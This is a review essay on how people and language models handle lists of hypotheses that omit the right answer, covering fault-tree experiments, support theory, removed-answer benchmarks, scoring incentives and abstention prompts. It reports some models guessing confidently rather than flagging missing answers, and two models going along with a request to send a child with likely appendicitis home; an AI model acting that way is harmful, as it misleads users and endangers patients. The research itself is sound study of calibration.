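Dawid's and Berk's results describe reasoners who follow Bayes' rule exactly with a fixed set of hypotheses, which people often don't do. In the coin example, a person who saw 516 heads might reject both hypotheses. That would break the rule, though it would be better calibrated than near-certainty in 0.6. But breaking the rule doesn't guarantee better calibration, because a person might instead ignore the poor fit and become even more confident in 0.6 than Bayes' rule prescribes.

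It is also hard to say what a language model's hypothesis set is. When a model's answer comes with 90% confidence, the model may not have divided probability among a list of alternatives. If a researcher showed that a model's behaviour on some task was close to Bayesian, Berk's theorem would suggest that the model will become too sure of the closest wrong hypothesis. Foster and Vohra proved that certain methods are calibrated, but their theorem gives no reason to think that a person or a language model uses one of them.

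## Experiments on people who judge incomplete lists

Psychologists have tested whether people allow for causes that are missing from a list. They leave out some known causes, add a category for everything else, and measure how much probability people give that category. If people allow fully for what is missing, the category's probability should rise by the amount they would have given the omitted causes.

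### A car that will not start

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), which first appeared in 1978. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches, and engineers use them to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. The tree in the experiment showed why a car might fail to start, with six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category called "all other problems".

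The experimenters asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to say how many delays each category caused. One group saw the full tree. A second saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned that the listed categories probably didn't cover every possibility, but did not mention the missing branches.

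*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how students divided a car's starting failures among the causes listed in a fault tree. Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". Students who saw the tree without the first three causes should have attributed the combined 46.8% to "other", but they attributed only 14.0% to it. The experimenters later repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

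| Group | People | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had | Share if the missing causes did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

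The last column shows the full-tree answers with the missing branches deleted and the rest rescaled to sum to 100%. The 29 students in the second row gave the battery 43.2%, exactly the rescaled figure, and were within one percentage point of the rescaled figures for fuel and engine. Although the instructions had warned them that the list was incomplete, on average they answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist.

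Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their figures suggest that the mechanics did somewhat better. The mechanics' estimates gave the three removed branches 38 percentage points, and about 41% of that moved to "other" when the branches were removed. Among students who saw the same tree, only 16% did. But the groups of mechanics were small, and even they gave "other" less than half of what it should have had.

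In a second study, leaving causes out of the tree again made the listed causes look more important. People who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

The figures in the "should have had" column come from other people's answers about the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment shows that people's answers depended on which causes the tree displayed, so the answers from the different trees can't all be accurate. It doesn't show which group was closest to the truth. Students who saw the full tree may have overestimated the starting and ignition systems because the tree drew attention to them.

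### Why the catch-all stays small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give "all other problems" too small a share. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who don't see an ignition branch may not think of ignition faults. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone who thinks of a corroded battery cable could count it under the battery or the starting system, and if the tree omits the starting system, they will count it under the battery. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the major causes, which would make a small share for "other" sensible.

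Russo and Kolzow varied the story they told people about a fault tree to make the tree more or less credible. They separately observed how people came up with causes of a fault and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability remained a plausible explanation, and they call it a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity made the problem worse whenever a tree's designer could not remove it. People had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible, but credibility did not explain any of the shortfall in the probability they gave to "other".

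The failure of the credibility explanation matters outside the laboratory because availability can affect any list, including one that people draw up themselves. If people gave "other" a small share only because they trusted the designer, the problem might disappear when they made their own lists. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains rarely expected a flood larger than those they had recently experienced. He blamed the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

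Even the small increases in "other" may not mean that people noticed that categories were missing. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier experiments in which people who knew little about a subject leaned towards giving every category an equal share. An equal share is 14% in a tree with seven categories and 25% in a tree with four, so this tendency would raise "other" in the shorter tree even for someone who noticed nothing missing. It could explain part of the increase among both students and mechanics.

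### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. When people compare hypothesis A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

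P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The theory's main assumption is about what happens when someone "unpacks" a general description by naming its parts. If A covers the same ground as A₁ and A₂ together, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more vivid, so the total support can rise but not fall. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Unpacking brought people closer to the truth in this case, since disease accounts for more than 90% of deaths in the statistics that Slovic and colleagues report.

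The theory explains why leaving alternatives unnamed produces overconfidence. Suppose a doctor compares pneumonia, with a support of 6, to "something else", with a support of 4, and so judges the probability of pneumonia to be 6/10, or 60%. A colleague then asks about bronchitis, heart failure and any other cause, which have supports of 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 7. The judged probability of pneumonia drops to 6/13, or 46%, though the doctor has learned nothing new about the patient. A catch-all for possibilities that nobody has conceived is the hardest case, because nobody can list them separately.

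### Lists that people make themselves

A person looking at a fault tree starts with somebody else's categories. Between 1977 and 1980, psychologists at the University of Oklahoma studied what happens when people must think of the hypotheses themselves. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) reviews this work, which the US Office of Naval Research funded.

In one experiment, the researchers chose the three most plausible hypotheses for each problem as the minimum for an adequate list. Only 19.9% of people thought of all three, half thought of at least two, and 92% thought of at least one. The researchers' choice of hypotheses could have influenced these figures, but Gettys and colleagues report similar results from later experiments with more objective standards.

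The researchers explain these failures by how people search memory. Each clue brings certain causes to mind, and people consider a cause further once enough clues have suggested it, rather than comparing every possible cause with all the clues. By giving people one, three or six clues, the researchers estimated that this threshold was between two and three clues. People then check the cause against the remaining clues and drop it if it doesn't fit. If this explanation is right, a cause might be consistent with all six clues and still never come to mind, because no two or three of them suggest it strongly enough.

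People also thought their lists were much more complete than they were. Gettys and colleagues trace both problems to memory. If people fail to retrieve a hypothesis, they can't use it to notice that their list is incomplete. Judging whether a hypothesis is plausible is hard for a similar reason, because people should compare it with hypotheses they haven't yet thought of as well as the ones on their list. Three of the researchers later wrote an article on these judgements, *Plausibility assessments in hypothesis generation* (Gettys, Mehle and Fisher, 1986).

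In *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, Thomas Mehle asked experts and novices to think aloud as they worked out what was wrong with a car. They also estimated the probability that the hypotheses they had produced included the true cause. The remaining probability belongs to the catch-all, so the experiment tested whether people reserve enough for causes they haven't listed. Mehle found that both groups had difficulty producing complete sets of hypotheses and were overconfident about the sets they produced.

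Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman offer a more mathematical explanation in *Where do hypotheses come from?* They propose that people bring hypotheses to mind one at a time, partly at random, with more probable ones coming up more often. People then estimate a hypothesis's probability from how often it came up. The estimates would match Bayes' rule if people could keep bringing hypotheses to mind indefinitely, but their time and attention are limited, so they do it only a few times.

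Suppose the true cause has a probability of 10% given the evidence, and someone makes five independent draws. The chance that it never comes up is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. If it doesn't come up, the person in effect gives it zero probability and divides all the probability among the causes that did. With twenty draws, the chance of missing it falls to 12%. In Dasgupta and colleagues' model, each hypothesis tends to resemble the one before it, so a person who starts with a hypothesis unlike the true cause could take even longer to reach it.

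In support theory, naming parts of a category can't lower its total support. In the sampling account of Dasgupta and colleagues, naming likely examples raises the category's judged probability, but naming unlikely ones can lower it, because people then start their search among improbable possibilities. Their experiments produced both effects. An analyst who illustrates "other causes" of a power failure with a meteorite strike may therefore make people take other causes less seriously.

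### Asking people to think again

If people overlook possibilities because they don't come to mind, prompting them to think harder might help, but general advice seems to do little. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, then chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 50 to 1 or higher, which imply at least 98% accuracy, they were right only 83% of the time.

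Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tried a more specific prompt. They asked general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, students answered some questions normally, and for others they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. In the second, students chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each, before stating their confidence. The table shows overconfidence in percentage points.

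| What students wrote | Normal questions | Questions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| One reason supporting their answer | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason contradicting their answer | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Listing every reason worked best. It lowered average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7%, while accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, though the rise in accuracy could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, only writing contradicting reasons improved calibration by a statistically significant amount, and the drop in overconfidence was not significant. Writing a supporting reason also took effort but had no effect, which suggests that people already do this unprompted. Contradicting reasons were harder to find. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 students in that group because they wrote only or mostly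 supporting reasons, but the improvement was still significant with those students included.

Students in the first experiment also rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and zero with the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer. Someone whose confidence depends on the case for their chosen answer will not become less sure when a strong rival is missing from the list, since they would have given the rival little attention even if it had been listed.

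Prompts to "consider the opposite" or "consider the alternative" don't always work. Lawyers predicting the results of their own cases were no better calibrated after thinking of reasons they might not achieve their goals.

Walters and colleagues suggest asking people what they don't know. They first had 134 students write the reasons for their confidence in their answers to quiz questions, then rate how much each reason concerned something unknown. Students who wrote more about unknowns were less overconfident. That might only mean that people who already feel unsure mention what they don't know, so the next two studies directly tested the effect of asking people what they don't know.

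In the first of these, 254 people answered eight questions with four options each. One group wrote two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right. Another group wrote two pieces of missing information that would help them decide. For instance, if asked which of four cars had the largest engine, they might write that they had never heard of one of the models.

| Prompt | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
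|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Consider the unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

The two prompts seem to work differently. People who considered an alternative were no less confident but gave more right answers, perhaps because some noticed that a rejected option was better. People who considered unknowns became less confident, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

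These questions were difficult, and people tend to be more overconfident on difficult questions, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Walters and colleagues therefore drew the questions for their last study at random from a large database. They gave 250 people ten two-option questions without a prompt and ten with one. Considering the unknowns lowered overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, while considering the alternative lowered it from 4.5 to 3.4. The difference between the two prompts could have been due to chance, so the evidence that considering the unknowns helps is stronger than the evidence that it works better than considering the alternative.

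Considering the unknowns seemed to lower confidence mainly on subjects where people were normally overconfident. On those subjects, such as the calories in food, it lowered overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. It had no significant effect where people were calibrated or underconfident. The difference in effect between the two kinds of subject just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, so it needs confirmation.

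The right answer was always among the options in both sets of experiments, so all the overconfidence came from how people weighed a complete list. The unknowns in Walters and colleagues' studies were missing facts, such as the size of an engine, rather than missing hypotheses. Their results make it plausible that the same prompt would lead people to reserve more probability for a catch-all, but none of these experiments offered one.

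### From familiar faults to novel problems

The review *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making* mentions medicine, intelligence analysis, auditing and fault detection in nuclear power plants as work in which professionals have to produce hypotheses. Laboratory tasks resemble the routine problems in these jobs more than the unprecedented ones. For example, cars fail to start every day, the causes are well known, and a mechanic who misses one may find out within the hour.

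Walters and colleagues expect their prompt to work only for "retrievable" unknowns, which people know enough to recognise once reminded. The prompt may help an analyst who forgot to ask whether a country has enriched uranium when judging whether it has nuclear weapons, but not one who never learned that uranium matters.

The fault-tree experiments also involved causes that people could recall. The mechanics certainly knew about ignition faults, since the group with the full tree gave them almost a quarter of the total. Mechanics still gave too little to a category that contained causes they dealt with at work, so it is hard to believe that experts automatically allow enough for causes they have never encountered.

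Experts facing something new may nevertheless be more cautious than mechanics facing a familiar fault, because they are more aware of their own ignorance. The evidence on this is thin. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. All seven were judging the same embankment, though, so one unexpected feature of the clay could have made all seven wrong. Repeating the test on many new problems would measure calibration properly, but the problems would become less new to the engineers as they went on.

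Experimenters also tell people that there is a problem and ask them to solve it. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) gives the example of a naval commander who, after a surprise attack, doesn't yet know the damage, whether the original goal is still within reach, or what resources remain. Even the best action given the commander's picture of the situation can be wrong if that picture leaves something out. Gettys suggests that people notice such problems when events differ from what they expected, but he had not yet tested this.

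Even experts who notice that a list is incomplete may not leave any probability for what is missing. As people become aware of how little they know, they tend to move towards equal probabilities for the listed options. An investigator who becomes completely unsure about four candidate causes may give each of them 25%. These still add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a fifth cause.

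## Experiments that remove the right answer from a model's options

In the fault-tree experiments, researchers left causes off a list and measured whether people gave more probability to "all other problems". Researchers run a similar test on AI language models, the removed-answer test, by deleting the correct option from a multiple-choice question. Every remaining option is wrong, so a model should answer that none of them fits, or at least lower its confidence. Many models choose a wrong option more than half the time. How confident they are when they do this is less clear, because most of the studies recorded only choices.

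### One question, before and after

In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos. One video is a news report about Christmas decorations, and the question asks for its genre.

| Original options | Altered options |
|---|---|
| News report on the history of Christmas decorations (correct) | Documentary on Christmas recipes |
| Documentary on Christmas recipes | Travel video about Christmas markets |
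| Travel video about Christmas markets | Tutorial on making ornaments |
| Tutorial on making ornaments | None of the above (correct) |

In another version, the researchers left out "none of the above" but told the model it could reply that no option was correct. In a third, they deleted the right answer and asked for a letter as usual. On one set of videos, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 68.9% of the original questions correctly. After the deletion, it chose "none of the above" 33.9% of the time when that was offered, and rejected every option 43.6% of the time when told that it could. With no hint, it objected only 2.4% of the time, and none of the other ten models objected more often.

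To object without a hint, a model has to ignore an instruction to pick a letter, so that last figure is weak evidence about what a model would conclude if it were allowed to reject every option. A model may also miss a deletion because it never knew the right answer. Wang and colleagues checked this for nine models and found that the odds of choosing "none of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher on questions that a model had originally answered correctly. The models still missed most of the deletions on those questions.

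### General-knowledge exams

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities when they chose among concrete options. They then replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", which was the right answer whenever it replaced the right option. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help.

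*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 later models on MMLU, a widely used exam that covers 57 subjects. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, scores hardly changed. When it replaced the right answer, they typically fell by 30% to 50%. An eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 fell from 63.2% to 28.5%, little better than guessing among four options. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The models choose "none of the above" too rarely when it is right, though the phrase itself evidently doesn't confuse them.

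Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same change with the words "none of the other answers". Accuracy dropped by between 10% and 93% of its original value, depending on the model and the set of questions. These are some of their results on MMLU in English:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
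| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did far worse than random guessing, so it must have been avoiding the right option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned this from exams, which often include this option but seldom make it the right answer. They also think the drops show how much models rely on memory, since recalling a familiar answer doesn't help once that answer is removed. Memorised questions can't be the main cause, though, because the average drop was 57% on MMLU, which is public, and still 50% on a private set of questions that the models had probably never seen.

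People find these questions harder too. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and others in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct. This relative drop of about a third is similar to that of the better models.

Some altered questions are also unfair. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct option is "a fetus", but if researchers delete it, "an embryo" is close enough that choosing it isn't a serious mistake. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, and its decisions matched a human's on 72.4% of a sample of 200, so some unfair questions probably remain.

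### Medical questions

In medicine, the disease a patient has may be missing from the list of diagnoses being considered. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, the hardest drawn from real cases in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They replaced the right answer with "none of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the hardest set, alongside three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" a quarter of the time and "I need assistance" a fifth.

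Although these replies differ in meaning, the replacement was the only option in each version that was not a mistake. A doctor who has ruled out every disease on a list, for example, can say "none of the above" and still have a good idea of what is wrong. In at least a quarter of the cases, GPT-5.2 rejected every listed answer under one wording and accepted one of them under another, so its choices must depend on something besides how probable the listed answers are.

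Guo and colleagues define the "humility deficit" as a model's accuracy on intact questions minus its rate of abstention on altered ones. The deficit generally grew with model size within the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It can grow even if larger models abstain more, as long as their accuracy rises by more percentage points. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and abstention rises from 20% to 40%, both the abstention rate and the deficit double.

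The paper's finding about longer lists is more worrying. Each additional wrong option lowered the abstention rate about twice as much as it lowered accuracy, and three to four times as much for GPT-5.2. Some of this drop is expected, because a longer list is more likely to contain something plausible. Still, adding hypotheses to a list that lacks the right one can make a model less likely to detect that the right one is missing.

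In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five leading models between November 2025 and April 2026. They mixed intact questions with an equal number of altered ones and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The questions came from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. The table shows how often each model chose an option on the altered questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that urged caution.

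| Model | MedQA, ordinary | MedQA, cautious | AfriMed-QA, ordinary | AfriMed-QA, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

All five models had an explicit option to abstain, but with the ordinary prompt, each chose a wrong answer more often than it abstained.

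### Why a model would guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the way developers score their models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is only 1%. Nine of the ten prominent language-model tests they examined used this kind of scoring. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

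A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering is worth p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only if

p > k/(1 + k).

A tester who wants answers only when confidence is above some threshold t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
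| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

With four options, a penalty of one third of a point for a wrong answer cancels the expected gain from blind guessing. Giving credit for abstaining also raises the confidence above which answering is the better choice. *I-CALM* (2026) includes a prompt that gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is higher than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7.

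Kalai and colleagues give a good reason for a model to avoid "I don't know", but their argument is less convincing for "none of the above", which earns a full point on an altered question. A model maximizes its expected score on these questions by picking the most probable option, so the scoring rule gives it no incentive to prefer a wrong diagnosis.

The rarity of faulty questions may explain that case better. Suppose one exam question in a hundred has no right answer, and options that look this poor are 20 times more likely when the right answer is missing than when it is present. The probability that it is missing is then only about 17%, so a sensible test-taker would still pick the best listed option. This habit works well for a model on ordinary exams but fails on an altered exam in which half or all of the questions have no right answer.

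According to Wang and colleagues, Góral and others found in 2025 that training a model to follow instructions made it worse at noticing invalid options. This result fits either explanation, since such training could teach a model both that questions have answers and that people like to get them.

### Getting models to abstain

In their cautious prompt, Handler and colleagues added a rule that the model must abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and told it that withholding judgement was always safer than guessing. The average rate of choosing a wrong option fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets of questions. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved the most but also lost more right answers, so some of its gain came from abstaining more often in general.

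Asking a model to check each option in writing can help too. When Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL, a video model, its rate of choosing "none of the above" on altered questions rose from 17.4% to 48.2%, while its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. Its replies also became more than a hundred times longer. Guo and colleagues found much smaller gains in medicine, where step-by-step reasoning raised abstention by an average of 8.5 percentage points on the easiest set and 2.4 on the real cases.

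Tam and colleagues retrained the small Llama 3 model on examples in which "none of the above" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In the more successful version, its accuracy when that option was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, and its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. But when "none of the above" was one of the wrong options, its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. The model had partly learned to recognize when the right answer was missing, and partly learned to choose "none of the above" more often whether or not it was right.

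### Questions without options

Because an exam format suggests that an answer exists, Handler and colleagues also tested the five models without one, on 861 health conversations from HealthBench, a collection annotated by doctors. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply showed premature closure, meaning that the model gave definite guidance when it should have asked for more information, expressed doubt or sent the patient to a doctor. With the ordinary prompt, 21% to 45% of replies showed premature closure. The cautious prompt reduced this by 4 to 8 percentage points.

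Premature closure appeared in 73% to 96% of replies when important information was missing but nothing seemed urgent, and in 5% to 36% when there were signs of an emergency. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond much better to explicit signs of danger than to missing information.

However, the standard for premature closure was strict. For the less urgent questions, it covered any direct answer that didn't first seek clarification. In one example, a patient described recurring hand tremors, and Grok 3 listed many possible causes before recommending a follow-up appointment. This reply scored very low on the doctors' criteria, even though it didn't commit to any one cause.

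The models did worst on 191 conversations that doctors had written to provoke unsafe replies. With the ordinary prompt, rates of premature closure ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 91% for DeepSeek R1, and with the cautious prompt they were still 51% to 82%. One conversation described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. They had considered the right diagnosis and failed because they did what the user asked, which is a serious fault but different from overlooking a hypothesis.

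### Low confidence and a bad decision

A model can choose a wrong option without being confident in it. Suppose it gives the four remaining diagnoses 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and picks the first. Its confidence is fairly low, as it should be, but a test that records only choices will treat this error the same as one made with 99% confidence.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish two kinds of miscalibration in premature closure. A model may be highly confident in a wrong diagnosis, or it may fail to recognise that asking a question or abstaining would be better. In the second case, it may have low confidence but answer anyway because its policy favours being responsive. They recommend testing models on pairs of answerable and unanswerable cases and recording both the confidence and the decision. Handler and colleagues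 used a similar design, and their multiple-choice prompt asked for a confidence between 0 and 1, but they reported only the choices. Models still answered 48% of the altered questions under the cautious prompt, which could therefore reflect either high confidence in wrong answers or a failure to follow the rule about abstaining.

There is good evidence that models differ in how readily they abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a test in which models answered short factual questions and later had the chance to abstain. GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B had almost the same accuracy, 64% and 65%, but GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the questions and Qwen on 9%. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right.

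Researchers can distinguish a bad confidence estimate from a bad policy for acting on it by stating a penalty for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) sets out a way to compare each decision with the best one given the model's stated confidence. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that says it is 60% confident should abstain, and answering shows a poor policy. A model that says it is 90% confident and answers wrongly is following the right policy with a bad estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes experiments that strengthened or weakened confidence signals inside models to see whether abstention changed. It reports that abstention depends on both those signals and the policy that turns them into a decision.

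### What happens to confidence

Few studies have measured a model's probabilities after removing the right answer from its options. Hu and colleagues reviewed developers' reports on major model releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration measurements.

Tam and colleagues measured confidence for one model, GPT-4o mini, as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. That probability fell by an average of only 0.03 when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. But the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, so the reasoning may already have determined the letter. Wang and colleagues compared six video models' probabilities before and after this replacement, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 were nearly certain of most of their answers in both conditions. The models usually gave "none of the above"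 a probability close to zero.

The newest and most informative figures come from *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026), which tested three "decision models" that return a probability for every option instead of writing text: TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) found that Jev is well calibrated on ordinary questions, with a median calibration error of about 0.03 across data sets.

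Munot gave the models lists, mostly of ten options, in which nothing was correct. In one task, the models were asked to pick the software tool that suited a request, and in another, the passage that supported the answer to a question. Munot chose the wrong options either at random or for their similarity to the right one. The third task was to identify which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a government had violated, in cases where it had violated none of those listed. The table gives the range across the three models.

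| Task | Average confidence with no "none of the above" | Share choosing "none of the above" when available |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, random options | 74–79% | 93–98% |
| Passages, random options | 49–71% | 100% |
| Passages, similar options | 61–67% | 79–88% |
| Human-rights articles | 83–87% | 7–37% |

A model that rated all ten options equally bad could have given each 10%, but these models' average confidence was at least 49%.

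In the two rows with random options, the models almost always chose "none of the above" when it was available, so they could easily tell that nothing else on the list fitted. Without it, they put most of the probability on one bad option in nearly every condition. Their high confidence in these easy cases came from having nowhere else to put the probability, but a reader who saw only the numbers would take it for real confidence.

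On the human-rights cases, an extra option helped much less. When exactly one listed article had been violated, the models' average confidence was within three percentage points of their accuracy. When none had been violated, they were more than 80% confident on average and usually chose an article even when they could reject them all. Munot's data include 655 cases in which the court found one violation and 153 in which it found none, so the right answer is missing from the list of articles in 19% of these cases. A model that was 85% confident in every case and right in 85% of those with a violation would be right in only 69% overall.

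GPT-6 Luna Decisions sometimes refused to return any probabilities, and the averages exclude those lists. It refused 46% of the lists of random options but about 4% of most other kinds of list. Munot sent one refused request again with small changes, and the model answered when the list included a fitting passage or "none of the above". Refusing can therefore work as a kind of abstention, at least when the options are plainly irrelevant. Jev and d1 never refused. All three are specialised systems, and a model that writes out its reasoning might respond differently.

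Another approach is to ask about each option separately, which allows a model to reject them all. Kadavath and colleagues showed models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. But half of the proposals in that test were true, whereas every option is false on a question with the right answer removed. More recent models aren't reliably calibrated when asked about options separately. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) adds up models' confidence in four options, of which only one could be right. The total should be at most 100%, with any remainder being the probability that none of the options is right. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the user had supposedly suggested the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the model itself had.

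## Tests in which the model must produce the candidates itself

A model answering an open question generates its own candidates instead of choosing from a list that omits the right answer, and it can express doubt about all of them. But the results are harder to interpret, partly because models tend to be overconfident on hard questions even when the candidates include every possibility.

### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

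Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. Almost all the models were underconfident on science trivia and on reading passages from a US college entrance exam, but they tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%.

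This is the hard-easy effect, which in people also includes underconfidence on easy questions. But logic problems differ from trivia in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, a test in which every question is of the same kind. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model predicts their age at death. The model then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability from US government life tables.

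The models lowered their confidence when their predictions had to be more precise, but not nearly enough. When a prediction could be off by up to 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability of being correct was 92.0%. When it had to be within one year of the correct answer, their average confidence fell to 34.2% and the real probability to 9.6%.

Michael and colleagues explain this by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy that varies less with difficulty than accuracy itself does. Suppose a model's confidence moves half as far from 70% as its accuracy does. It would state 80% on questions it gets right 90% of the time, making it underconfident by 10 points, and 40% on questions it gets right 10% of the time, making it overconfident by 30 points.

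The hard-easy effect is therefore a rival explanation for overconfidence when the truth is missing. If a model never generates the right answer to a question, its accuracy on that question is zero, which makes the question as hard as possible. If the model's confidence falls too little as questions get harder, it would then be overconfident even if it had no special trouble noticing that its list was incomplete. LifeEval shows that the effect doesn't depend on incomplete lists, since any model can list the ages at which people die. To show that a missing answer adds to overconfidence, a researcher would have to compare questions where the model never generates the right answer with questions where it generates the right answer but chooses a wrong one, and the model would have to get both kinds wrong equally often.

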